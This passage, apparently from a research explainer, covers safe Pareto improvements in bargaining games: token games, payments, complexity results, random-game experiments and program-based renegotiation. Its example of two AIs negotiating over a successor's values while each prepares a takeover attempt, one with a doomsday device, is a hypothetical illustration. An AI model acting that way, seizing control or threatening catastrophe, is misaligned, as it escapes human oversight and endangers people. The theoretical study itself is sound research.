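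Three further assumptions keep the sale from changing how the players behave. First, the players make no commitments before the sale except agreeing to the token game. Otherwise they could raise the price by committing to Dare more often. Second, the bettor has no influence on play, since a bettor who would collect 24 from a clash would gain by paying a player to Dare. Third, the players learn nothing about each other from the price.

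To see why the last assumption matters, suppose both drivers plan to Dare and each expects the other to swerve. A well-informed bettor would pay nearly 24. Each driver would receive almost 12, lose 9 in the token game, and end up with almost 3. But a driver who saw that price would realise that the other was about to Dare, and would change plans. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest holding the money in escrow to keep the price hidden until the players have moved.

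If no outsider will estimate the probability of each outcome, two groups in separate disputes can swap securities, so that each receives money when the other has a clash. We can tell that this can't hurt without knowing any probabilities, though the gain is uncertain. The swap requires that neither group can influence the other's dispute.

### Using delegates who don't share the parties' payoffs

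Rescaling is limited because the parties' real payoffs must also motivate the players in the token game. This constraint disappears if the parties use delegates and can choose what the delegates care about. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider token games in which the delegates' payoffs differ from the parties' own. In Symmetric Chicken, for instance, the delegates could treat a token clash as worth −9 while the parties translate it into both swerving.

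With this power, an SPI exists whenever at least one possible default outcome is inefficient, which is the same condition as for default-conditional commitments. The parties must still be able to trust the altered payoffs, and their two-stage procedure must not change how much they value the original outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the second requirement may fail in Chicken if people admire drivers for accepting a grave risk.

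Even then, the safety requirement can rule out changes that would help both parties on average. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, each player chooses a, b or c. If only one player chooses c, that player gets −100 and the other gets 10. If both choose c, each gets 3.

Dominance removes c for both players, which leaves a game of Chicken. If both play a, each gets −5. If only one does, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. Suppose the delegates would reach (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) half the time. Each party then gets 2 on average, so both would expect to do better by agreeing to play c, which gives each 3. But (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both efficient, so an SPI must leave both unchanged and can't improve the result. A party that is sure of these odds therefore gives up an average gain of 1 by insisting on a guarantee that it will never do worse.

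### How hard is it to find one?

The parties can look for an SPI by hand in a game as small as Chicken, but they need a computer for larger games. How the amount of computation grows with the size of the game depends on the type of commitment.

An SPI with altered payoffs requires a copy of the reduced game inside the original one, with every outcome at least as good for every party. Finding one resembles looking for a small network of a given shape inside a larger network. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such an SPI exists is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed solution is therefore quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

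If the players have m actions in total and l of these remain in the reduced game, a search takes on the order of mˡ steps. For the Demand Game, where m is 8 and l is 4, that is about 4,000 steps. With 40 actions, 20 of which remain, it is about 10³² steps.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether any disarmament SPI exists is also NP-complete, even if only one of two players can give up actions. Checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Computer scientists know no efficient method for solving this problem, but generally believe it is easier than NP-complete problems. If the parties will consider giving up only a limited number of actions, they can test every possibility, so finding a disarmament SPI is no harder than graph isomorphism.

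In correlated token games, the parties don't have to search for a way to match actions, because they create the token actions themselves and can match them to the actions of the reduced game from the start. They only need to find suitable payoffs, which they can do with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The time this takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game.

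With payments, the program is especially short. If W is the highest total in the original game, and v ranges over the payoff combinations in the reduced game, the parties choose each mᵢ and bᵢ to maximise the sum of all the gains, mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ − vᵢ, subject to:

- mᵢ ≥ 0 for every player i
- mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every player i and every v
- the sum of mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ over all players is at most W for every v

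The program for Asymmetric Chicken has only four unknowns. The parties can replace the sum of gains with another goal, such as the smallest average gain among the players. For burning or plain tokens, the program also needs unknowns for the probabilities in each lottery.

Sometimes the best solution has mᵢ = 0, which would give player i the same payoff whatever happens. The token game would then not be isomorphic to the original, because player i would have no reason to choose one action over another. The parties can get as close to this solution as they like by making mᵢ tiny but positive, so there is no best SPI. In practice, a tiny mᵢ makes the isomorphism assumption less plausible, because player i then has almost nothing at stake.

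### How often do random games have one?

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 for each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, repeatedly removed strictly dominated actions, and checked which kinds of SPI each game allowed. The run took about 17 hours on a laptop, so the NP-complete search for altered payoffs was manageable at these sizes.

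Simple SPIs, in which the players agree on a single outcome or lottery, serve as a baseline. The table gives percentages of all games.

| Method | An SPI exists | Only one player can gain | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered payoffs | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Single agreed outcome or lottery | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Plain tokens | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Tokens with burning | 10.6 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Single agreed outcome or lottery, with payments | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 |
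| Altered payoffs with payments | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Tokens with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 13.3 |

Without payments, token games add little to what simple SPIs achieve. Any game with a simple SPI also has a token SPI, because the players can move every payoff slightly towards the agreed outcome. Plain tokens work in 9.0 percent of all games, but for 7.5 percentage points of that, the players could have agreed on one outcome or lottery instead. Burning raises the total only by adding games in which one player gains, consistent with the two-player theorem.

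Tokens with payments stand out, but in 33.0 percent of all games they can benefit only one player, as in Asymmetric Chicken. When payoffs are random, exactly one outcome has the highest total, and it often gives one player their best payoff in the reduced game. That player's other payoffs can then rise, but the other player's payoffs usually can't. Counting only games where both can gain, tokens with payments lead altered payoffs with payments by just 13.3 percent to 12.1 percent.

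The size of the gains follows a similar pattern. Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much the best SPI of each kind would raise the players' total payoff if every outcome in the reduced game were equally likely. The average gain across all the games was about 0.15 for tokens with payments and between 0.04 and 0.05 for altered payoffs, plain tokens and tokens with burning.

The rates also depend on which actions count as dominated. An action can be worse than a random mixture of two others even if neither of them always beats it. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld removed such actions too, the rate rose from 9.0 to 13.5 percent for plain tokens and from 46.3 to 51.6 percent for tokens with payments. Removing more actions usually helps because it leaves fewer outcomes that the SPI has to improve. The ranking was similar when they drew the payoffs from a normal distribution instead.

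The experiment is good evidence about which methods apply more widely, but we can't use it to estimate what share of real disputes has an SPI. Random games have no outcome like a war or a strike, which is far worse for everyone than any agreement. Real bargaining also tends to offer several efficient agreements that favour different sides, and two of these in the reduced game are enough to rule out both plain tokens and burning.

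Ties matter even more for payments. If two parties are dividing a fixed sum of money, every agreement has the same total, as in Symmetric Chicken. Payments then can't produce an SPI unless some option outside the reduced game is worth more. Exact ties essentially never happen when a computer draws payoffs at random, so the games behind the 46.3 percent figure include almost no disputes of this kind.

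A payoff table can also make SPIs look rarer than they are, because it lists only the actions someone thought to include. Two countries fighting over water could perhaps build a shared reservoir that neither would build by default. If the reservoir raises the countries' total payoff enough, it plays the same role as Concede, and payments can turn the extra value into an SPI.

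## Can parties renegotiate a failed bargain without a new dispute over how?

Token games and altered payoffs change the game before anyone bargains, while renegotiation comes afterwards. The parties make their original demands and replace the outcome with a better one only if those demands clash. This is a kind of default-conditional commitment, so it can help in games such as Symmetric Chicken, where plain token games can't. But the parties have to establish what would have happened without renegotiation and agree on what should happen instead.

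### Programs that read each other

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* meets the first of these requirements by assuming that the parties bargain through computer programs. In a program game, each party writes a program, and all parties submit at the same time. Each program then reads the others' code and outputs an action in the underlying game, such as Dare or Swerve.

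This ability can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1984 the economist R. Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 2, so neither player gains by switching.

In an example from DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, two people have their AI assistants choose one of three times for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

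A flexible program asks for its owner's favourite slot, but accepts the other owner's if the other program is stubborn, meaning that its code is "always choose my owner's slot". If each person thinks the other has probably submitted a flexible program, each does best to submit a stubborn one, and the two stubborn programs choose different slots. This can happen even though the programs can read each other's code perfectly, because their owners have to choose them without knowing which program the other person will submit.

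This is a subjective equilibrium, meaning each party's program is best given that party's beliefs about the other's program, even if those beliefs are wrong. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use this concept because an ordinary Nash equilibrium would rule out the failures they want to study.

The setting is idealised in that the parties must be able to read code exactly and tell whether a program follows a certain template, and every program must finish running. But real commitments can have some of the same features. A country could write a climate bill whose terms depend on those of other countries' bills, and a blockchain contract can make a payment depend on what other contracts contain.

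### Keeping the demand and replacing the clash

A renegotiation program contains a party's original program and a rule for making proposals. For every outcome, the rule proposes either that same outcome or one that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The program then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it does what the original program would have done.
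2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. It compares what the two parties' rules propose in place of that outcome.
4. If the proposals match, it carries out its part of the new outcome. If they differ, it carries out its part of the old one.

The result is therefore either the original outcome or an improvement that both parties proposed. If they use the same rule, this is an SPI whatever their original programs were. For example, the people trying to meet could both use a rule that replaces every missed meeting with Slot 3, which would give each of them 1 instead of 0.

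DiGiovanni gives an example with higher stakes. Two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over the values they will give a successor, and each will try to take over if they fail to agree. Under their original programs, A demands a 50 percent share for its values no matter what, while B demands 80 percent for its own and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so B's device goes off.

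Now suppose both AIs put their original programs inside renegotiation programs, and both propose that if their demands clash, each will attempt a takeover without using a doomsday device. A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80. The programs detect the clash and find that the proposals match, so the AIs fight without the device. If A had submitted only its original program, B's renegotiation program would have done what B's original program would have done, and the device would have gone off.

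The AIs still fight under this improvement. They could lose less by proposing a simulated war and committing to honour its result, which is why DiGiovanni classes simulated conflict as a form of renegotiation. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100. If they went to war over it, Country A would have a 60 percent chance of winning, and each country would suffer losses worth 30.

| | Country A expects | Country B expects |
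|---|---|---|
| **Real war** | 60 − 30 = 30 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| **Simulated war** | 60 | 40 |

Each country keeps the chance of winning it had before and avoids the losses from fighting. As with other SPIs, the countries don't need to agree on the odds beforehand, as long as both trust the simulation.

### The SPI selection problem

The countries could also replace the war with a lottery for the territory. Country A expects 30 from war and Country B expects 10, so any lottery that gives A between a 30 and a 90 percent chance of winning leaves neither country worse off. Within that range, A prefers 90 percent and B prefers 30. If each program proposes its own country's favourite, the proposals don't match and the countries go to war.

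There may be many safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and the parties can fail to coordinate on one for the same reasons they failed to coordinate in the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

In symmetric Chicken, renegotiation can closely resemble the original game. Player 1 would like to replace the crash with (5, 1), and Player 2 with (1, 5). If one insists and the other gives way, they get 5 and 1 respectively, but if both insist, they crash. Lotteries allow compromises, but then each player can demand any payoff from 1 to 5, and they crash if the demands add up to more than 6. Any two demands that add up to exactly 6 are an equilibrium, so the theory again gives no way to choose among them. It is fair to object that renegotiation has only given the players a second chance to make incompatible demands.

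But losing the second dispute can still be far better than the original conflict. If the drivers replace the crash with any efficient outcome, each gets at least 1 instead of −9. The driver who gets the better deal gains 14 and the other gains 10, which is 71 percent of the most it could have gained. If the crash were worth −99, the figure would be 96 percent. When conflict is catastrophic, almost all the benefit of an SPI comes from avoiding it, so which SPI the parties choose matters much less.

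The same could be said of the original game, in which a driver who swerves gives up 4 to avoid losing 10, and yet the drivers crashed. Renegotiation differs because a driver can be stubborn at first, give way only after a clash, and still get 5 whenever the other one swerves.

Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggest such a policy, in which a party accepts any SPI the others ask for, as long as no further safe improvement on it exists. This solves the selection problem if one party follows the policy and the other doesn't. But suppose Player 2 knows beforehand that Player 1 will accept (1, 5) after a clash. Daring then gives him 5 whatever she does, so he has no reason to swerve. A party that wants to be flexible about the SPI therefore needs to limit how much it offers.

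### How often do the parties want different SPIs?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured the selection problem in the 350,000 random games they used to find how often SPIs exist. For each game and each method, they treated the choice of an SPI as a separate bargaining problem in which the players play the original game if they fail to agree. As before, they measured each player's gain as if every outcome in the reduced game were equally likely.

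The players have a real dispute if both can gain but their favourite SPIs differ. For those games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld calculated how much a player gains under the other player's favourite SPI, as a share of the most that player could gain from any SPI. They also calculated this share under Nash's standard of fair division, which maximises the product of the two gains. All the figures below are percentages.

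| Method | Real dispute, of all games | Real dispute, of games where both can gain | Share of maximum gain at the other's favourite | Share under Nash's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered payoffs | 0.22 | 3 | 46 | 82 |
| Single agreed outcome or lottery | 2.66 | 35 | 14 | 67 |
| Plain tokens | 3.17 | 39 | 15 | 68 |
| Tokens with burning | 3.17 | 39 | 14 | 68 |
| Single agreed outcome or lottery, with payments | 5.37 | 53 | 10 | 55 |
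| Altered payoffs with payments | 7.43 | 61 | 7 | 54 |
| Tokens with payments | 8.35 | 63 | 9 | 62 |

In most games where tokens with payments can help both players, the players want different SPIs. A player who gives in completely in these disputes keeps only about 9 percent of its maximum gain. Payments make disputes more common because they let the players divide the same total in many ways, and every extra unit for one player comes from the other.

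With altered payoffs, real disputes are rare, probably because there are often few SPIs to choose from. This method replaces each outcome with another from the same table, so the number of possible SPIs is finite, whereas lotteries and payments provide a continuous range. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players use copies of the same action in the altered game, which gives them more ways to build it, the share of all games with a real dispute rose from 0.22 to 0.68 percent.

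The 46 percent figure comes from only 759 games, and each row covers a different set of games, so we can't conclude that the players in any particular dispute would do better by switching from tokens to altered payoffs.

The last column may also make agreement look easier than it is. With tokens and payments, players get on average 62 percent of their maximum gain under Nash's standard of fairness, and the average changes little under three other well-known standards. But this average covers both players, so it can stay the same even if one standard favours Player 1 and another favours Player 2.

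Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that both players know how much each SPI is worth to the other. In practice, an SPI's worth to a player depends on what that player expects to happen by default. Those expectations are private, and players have reason to misstate them. This would make the selection problem harder than the table suggests. But a loser who kept 71 percent of its maximum gain, as in Symmetric Chicken, would do much better than the loser in a typical random game, where no outcome is as bad as a crash.

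### Proposing many outcomes at once

If each program proposes a single outcome, renegotiation fails whenever the two proposals differ. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé make agreement easier with set-valued renegotiation, in which each program names a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap; otherwise, the original outcome stands.

Suppose the drivers in Symmetric Chicken would crash by default. Player 1 wants (4, 2) and Player 2 wants (2, 4). If these are their only proposals, they crash. Each player could instead accept every improvement on the crash that gives the other at most 2. Neither player's set includes the outcome the other wants, but both sets include (2, 2). The drivers can produce this payoff with a lottery in which both swerve with probability 11/12 and crash with probability 1/12.

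Each driver gets 2 instead of −9, but the result is inefficient because the payoffs total 4 when they could have totaled 6. Player 1 loses nothing by also accepting the poorer outcomes, as long as the programs never choose one when everyone could do better within the overlap. If Player 2 will accept any improvement, the best outcomes in the overlap run from (4, 2) to (5, 1), so Player 1 gets at least 4.

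In that case the programs still need a rule for choosing between (4, 2) and (5, 1), which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call a selection function. They argue that the parties won't fight over this rule, because a party can make up for an unfavourable one by changing its set. Suppose the rule always picks the outcome in the overlap that is best for Player 1. Player 2 can respond by accepting only outcomes that give him at least 2. The rule then picks (4, 2), as would a rule that favoured Player 2. More generally, the players can reach any result under one rule that they could have reached under another.

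The parties then need to choose the same rule, but none of them has a reason to prefer one over another, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. This assumes that they expect each other to adjust their sets fully to the rule. A party that thinks its counterpart will use the same set under every rule would still prefer a rule that favours it.

### The least that each party can count on

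Sets make agreement more likely, but they need not overlap. How much improvement can the parties count on if each chooses its program for its own benefit? DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé answer with the Pareto meet minimum, a term they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. This is the payoff profile that gives each party the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome:

uᵢᴾᴹᴹ = min uᵢ(a), taken over all efficient outcomes a.

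In Symmetric Chicken, the efficient outcomes run from (5, 1) to (1, 5), including the lotteries between them. Each driver's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). The drivers could reach it exactly by crashing with probability 1/6 and otherwise both swerving. In the meeting example, the Pareto meet minimum is also (1, 1), the same payoffs as Slot 3.

In a bargaining dispute, a party's lowest efficient payoff is usually what it gets by conceding everything to the other side. Renegotiation therefore guarantees that no party does worse than if it had fully conceded.

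To obtain this guarantee, each party adds certain outcomes to its set. Suppose the two players' programs would otherwise end in a crash. Player 1 adds every outcome that gives Player 2 exactly 1 and herself at least 1, from (1, 1) to (5, 1). If Player 2 does the same, he adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 5). Both additions include (1, 1), so the sets now overlap.

In general, if the programs would otherwise reach outcome a, party i adds the outcomes a′ in which

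- uᵢ(a′) ≥ max(uᵢᴾᴹᴹ, uᵢ(a)) for party i itself, and
- uⱼ(a′) = max(uⱼᴾᴹᴹ, uⱼ(a)) for the other party j.

The paper calls these outcomes party i's Pareto meet projection. In them, the other party never gets more than its lowest efficient payoff or what it would have received anyway, whichever is larger.

The outcomes a party adds must depend on the other party's program. Suppose Player 1 accepts (1, 1) from everyone. This helps her against a program that would otherwise lead to a crash. But with another program, she would have agreed on (3, 0). Neither (3, 0) nor (1, 1) is better for both drivers, so the selection function might now choose (1, 1), and she would lose 2. With a conditional set, she can add (1, 1) in the first case and only outcomes from (3, 1) to (5, 1) in the second. The paper calls this conditional set-valued renegotiation.

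The theorem needs three conditions. First, the parties can vary outcomes continuously, for instance with lotteries. Second, the selection function is transitive, meaning that if the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the old choice, the new choice is also at least as good for everyone. A selection function would violate this if it switched from (2, 2) to (5, 1) when (3, 3) became available, because Player 2 would do worse. Third, the parties are certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these outcomes.

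Suppose some party gets less than its Pareto meet minimum in a subjective equilibrium. By the theorem, if every party adds its projection, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every party gets at least its Pareto meet minimum.

The proof compares Player 1's old program with the extended one against every program that she thinks Player 2 might use:

- If Player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes.
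- If it accepts some of them and there would otherwise have been no agreement, the programs choose one of the added outcomes. All of these are at least as good for both players as the original outcome.
- If it accepts some of them and the programs would have agreed anyway, the added outcomes are at least as good for both as the old agreement. Transitivity then ensures that the new agreement is too.

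So the addition never hurts Player 1, and the same argument applies to Player 2. Once both players have made the addition, their sets must overlap at an outcome that gives each at least the minimum. Neither player has to know what the other wants or agree on a fair division.

The argument shows only that the addition does no harm. Similar reasoning would support Player 1 adding just (5, 1), her favourite. If each player added only a favourite, the additions wouldn't overlap. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore assume that a party who expects to do equally well with a larger set chooses the larger one. They think this assumption doesn't commit the parties to accepting everything, because some additions can do harm. For example, if Player 1 also added (3, 3), a Player 2 who would have accepted (5, 1) could drop it from his set and get 3 instead of 1. He gains nothing by dropping it if she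 adds only outcomes that give him 1.

Rabin had already shown that players who talk before a game are guaranteed at least this minimum if they know each other's strategies, but not if they can be wrong about each other. Renegotiation programs restore this guarantee for parties with mistaken beliefs, as long as those beliefs satisfy the third condition.

### Why the guarantee stops there

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that the drivers need not reach anything better than (1, 1) by renegotiating again. This holds for any fixed number of rounds, even if both drivers gain in every round.

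Suppose there are ten rounds. Player 1 thinks that by the last round, Player 2's program will most likely accept any outcome that gives her up to 4.9, with a small chance that it will accept anything. To get 4.9, she has to let Player 2 have 1.1, so over the ten rounds she raises the maximum payoff she will allow him from just above 1 to 1.1. If Player 2 has the same beliefs about her, he does the same. After ten rounds of small improvements, each player has 1.1.

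The example uses a figure of 1.1, but for any margin above the Pareto meet minimum, however small, some beliefs meet the theorem's conditions and leave every party within that margin. This holds in any bargaining problem with the same kind of continuous range of outcomes where no two parties can get their best payoffs together. The parties may do better, but the theorem's conditions don't guarantee it.

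The Pareto meet minimum may be very low. In the Demand Game, an armed country can take everything from an unarmed one, for payoffs of 5 and −5. This outcome is efficient because no outcome gives the winner more than 5. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the Pareto meet minimum is (−5, −5), which is worse than the (−3, −3) from war. Renegotiation never leaves a party below its default, but here the theorem does not guarantee any improvement on war.

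The Seaway Dispute has the same problem. A country can get −10 in an efficient outcome, which is also what it gets if both countries send their navies to the disputed part. The token game described earlier raises the average payoff after that clash to −4 for each country, so in this case it provides a guarantee that the renegotiation theorem doesn't.

Extra options can weaken the guarantee even if nobody would choose them by default. Chicken with Concede, for example, adds an efficient outcome worth 8 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2. This lowers Player 2's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 0, even though Concede is strictly dominated for him.

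The bound is most useful when surrender is bad but conflict is far worse. In the doomsday device example, A is sure to do at least as well as in a future shaped entirely by B's values. The guaranteed improvement over destruction is large if A thinks such a future would still be much better than destruction, but very small if A thinks it would be almost as bad.

### A flaw in the algorithm, and a proposed repair

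The extended program offers the fallback to every counterpart that uses conditional set-valued renegotiation, no matter how aggressively the counterpart renegotiates. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that this invites exploitation, because a counterpart has little to lose by holding out for more.

Suppose the drivers' programs would have agreed on (3, 3) after a clash. Player 2 could write a program that accepts (3, 3) from most programs but behaves differently towards any program that offers the fallback. Against those, it accepts only (1, 5) and the fallback itself. Let r be the chance that Player 1's program gives in and accepts (1, 5). Holding out is then worth the following to Player 2:

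- without the fallback, 5r − 9(1 − r), which is more than 3 if r is above 6/7
- with the fallback, 5r + 1(1 − r), which is more than 3 if r is above 1/2

Player 2 now has reason to hold out even if he thinks Player 1's program is only slightly more likely than not to give in. If it doesn't give in, each driver gets 1, and Player 1 has lost 2 by offering the fallback. The theorem still follows from its assumptions. One of them is that Player 2's program won't respond to the offer by removing outcomes such as (3, 3), but the algorithm as written gives him a reason to make it do so.

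The proposed repair makes the offer conditional. Player 1's program would add the fallback only if Player 2's program doesn't bargain harder because of it. If Player 2 holds out to take advantage of the fallback, he loses it and again risks getting −9. He then has no reason to hold out unless he would have done so without the fallback.

To apply this condition, Player 1's program has to work out how Player 2's program would have responded if there had been no fallback. In a program game, it can do this by reading Player 2's code, but parties with less insight into each other may be unable to. Player 1's program must also let the crash happen if Player 2 breaks the condition, even though both drivers would by then prefer (1, 1). The repair looks straightforward to DiGiovanni, who has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

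## Would each party choose to take part, and would it then demand more?

If both drivers in Chicken use renegotiation programs, each does at least as well as if both had used the original programs inside them. It doesn't follow that each driver would choose to use one, or that the drivers would have written the same original programs if renegotiation had been impossible. DiGiovanni treats both as further questions that the definition of an SPI leaves open. The inequality Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) compares everyone adopting f with nobody adopting it, while holding the original programs p fixed. A party deciding whether to join has to consider how the others will treat it if it stays out, and the parties may choose different original programs if they expect f to apply.

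### A cheaper crash in Chicken

Suppose the drivers in Symmetric Chicken agree that if both would have Dared, each will get 1 instead of −9. This is the least that the renegotiation theorem guarantees them. If their plans are already fixed, the agreement can only help. But if they hear about it before they make their plans, they face this game:

| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
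| **Player 1 Dares** | 1, 1 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the other driver Dares, both actions yield 1. If the other driver Swerves, Dare yields 5 and Swerve yields 3. So Dare is never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the other driver will Swerve. Two drivers who would have Swerved and got 3 each may now both Dare and get 1 each.

The drivers' incentives depend on c, the payoff each gets after a clash. If c is below 1, each driver Dares with probability 2/(3 − c) in the random equilibrium and expects a payoff of 3 − 4/(3 − c). If c is between 1 and 3, Dare strictly dominates Swerve, so both Dare and each gets c.

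| Payoff after a clash | Chance that each driver Dares | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | 17% | 2.67 |
| −2 | 40% | 2.20 |
| 0 | 67% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.00 |

If the drivers respond fully to the change, making the crash less harmful hurts them until a clash is worth more than 8/3 to each. Even when a clash is worth 3 to each, the most the game can give both of them, a driver who would have won by default drops from 5 to 3.

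Economists call this moral hazard. People take more risks when they know they won't bear all the losses, as when a driver with good insurance parks carelessly.

An isomorphism SPI gives the parties no new reason to demand more within the game. For example, in the version of Chicken that halves every payoff and adds 2.5, a driver who knows about the change has no new reason to Dare. The same is true of any token game in which the parties receive the rescaled payoffs themselves.

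The Demand Game is less secure, because its SPI relies on a false payoff of −3 for a clash that really gives each country 1. Suppose Aliceland can choose between a cautious delegate and one who always demands. The aggressive delegate might start a war without the SPI, but with it he gets Aliceland more than the cautious one would: 1 instead of 0 if Bobbesia demands, and 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia refrains. Both countries would therefore like to appoint aggressive delegates. The false payoff stops the delegates from demanding more, but it doesn't affect whoever appoints them.

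### Two ways that joining can backfire

A party's willingness to use an SPI may lead its counterpart to bargain harder. DiGiovanni distinguishes a counterpart that joins the SPI from one that stays out. (A third risk, the selection problem, is that the parties insist on different SPIs.)

A counterpart that joins may raise its demands because it expects a clash to do it less harm. The natural protection is to join only if the counterpart doesn't raise its demands, as in the proposed repair to the renegotiation algorithm. But this condition has no effect on a counterpart that stays out, because it has no SPI benefits to lose.

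Suppose Player 1 plans to Dare and is considering whether to offer renegotiation. If Player 2 also joins and would have Dared anyway, the offer raises her payoff by 10, from −9 to 1. If Player 2 stays out and the offer leads him to Dare when he would otherwise have swerved, it lowers her payoff by 14, from 5 to −9. If she thinks the offer has a 10 percent chance of preventing a crash, she should make it only if the chance that it causes one is below about 7 percent.

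DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé exclude such provocation in their theorem with *non-punishment assumptions*. They assume each party believes that its counterpart won't bargain harder in response to the party's willingness to renegotiate or its offer of the fallback outcome.

The argument for these beliefs is that harder bargaining would be pointless. In DiGiovanni's version, A offers B a fallback on the same condition as in the repair. B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so A has no reason to expect B to do so.

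A similar argument applies when the counterpart stays out of renegotiation, because a renegotiation program then does what the original program would have done. If Player 2 sees from Player 1's code that she will Dare against him, the extra lines about renegotiation give him no reason to expect anything else.

This reasoning assumes that the parties set their demands using detailed information about each other. DiGiovanni reports an objection from James Faville and Lukas Finnveden that parties may prefer to use coarse information, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all. A party that responds to every detail of its counterpart's commitments can be exploited by a counterpart that designs those commitments to extract concessions. Ignoring the details prevents this, so a party might respond only to the broad type of opponent it faces.

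Suppose Player 2 does not use SPIs and sees only whether the other driver uses them. He believes that drivers who use SPIs Dare one time in ten and that other drivers Dare one time in four. Daring is better for him if the chance that the other driver Dares is below 1/6, so he Dares against every SPI user and swerves for everyone else. If Player 1 plans to Dare, she gets 5 without the SPI and −9 with it, even though her program would treat him the same in both cases.

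If SPI users were tougher than average, the same coarse rule would work in Player 1's favour. So whether the assumption holds depends partly on who uses SPIs and what others believe about them, which we can't settle by examining the algorithm. DiGiovanni lists how robust the results are to this objection as an open research question.

### Three ways for demands to stay the same

A counterpart will want some assurance that an SPI doesn't lead to higher demands, but it isn't obvious what "higher" should be compared with. DiGiovanni offers three working definitions and warns that they may change. Let pᵢ be the program that party i chooses as the input to the SPI, and let d be the demands that a program makes.

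- **Demand preservation.** The SPI doesn't alter the demands in the original program, so d(f(p)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ).
- **Participation independence.** The SPI preserves demands, and party i would have chosen the same pᵢ if the others had used their original programs instead of joining.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** The SPI preserves demands, and party i would have chosen the same pᵢ if it had *believed* that the others would use their original programs.

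Demand preservation is a property of the change itself. A renegotiation program preserves demands because it makes the original demand and proposes something else only after the parties' demands clash. The other two properties also concern how the party chose its original demand.

Under participation independence, a party's demands don't depend on whether its counterpart joins, so the counterpart can't weaken its own bargaining position by joining. This part of the condition holds automatically when the parties choose their programs simultaneously, as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume, because no party can react to a choice it hasn't seen. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, participation independence is enough to give each party a reason to join.

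But participation independence isn't enough to prevent moral hazard, as the milder crash in Chicken illustrates. Suppose both drivers expect renegotiation and therefore choose Dare. Neither has seen what the other chose, so participation independence holds. With both choosing Dare, each is right to join, because joining yields 1 and staying out yields −9. Yet without the possibility of renegotiation, both might have swerved and got 3. Foreknowledge independence fails here, because at least one driver, knowing there would be no renegotiation, would have swerved.

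DiGiovanni gives the example of a party that demands 60 percent of a pie whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that the counterpart would stay out. To see how this could happen, suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. B will accept an equal split, and A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B will accept 40 and let A have 60. If B refuses, both get nothing, unless both have joined an SPI that gives each of them 30. A's expected payoffs are:

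| | A expects B to join | A expects B to stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 50** | 50 | 50 |
| **A demands 60** | 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5 | 0.75 × 60 = 45 |

A expects B to join, so it commits to demanding 60 whether or not B does. This commitment satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

If B is going to refuse A's demand, it should join the SPI, because it then gets 30 instead of 0. But B would have done even better if A had known from the start that B would never join, because A would then have demanded 50. B therefore has a reason to build a reputation for rejecting SPIs before A sets its demand. Participation independence doesn't remove this reason, although it does remove B's reason to reject the SPI once A has set its demand.

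A's higher demand can also leave both parties worse off. If A wrongly expects B to take part, there is a 25 percent chance that they get nothing when they could have split the pie equally. DiGiovanni counts this in favour of foreknowledge independence. If developers give their AI an SPI but keep its demands at what they would have been if it couldn't rely on the SPI, they at least don't make conflict more likely with AIs that refuse to use SPIs.

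DiGiovanni is less sure exactly why foreknowledge independence should be required, although some researchers consider it important. It is also harder to achieve. A gives up 2.5 units by demanding 50 when it expects B to join, so it needs a reason not to demand more, such as B's refusal to join otherwise. B would then have to establish what A would have demanded if A had not expected B to join.

### The merchant and the bandits

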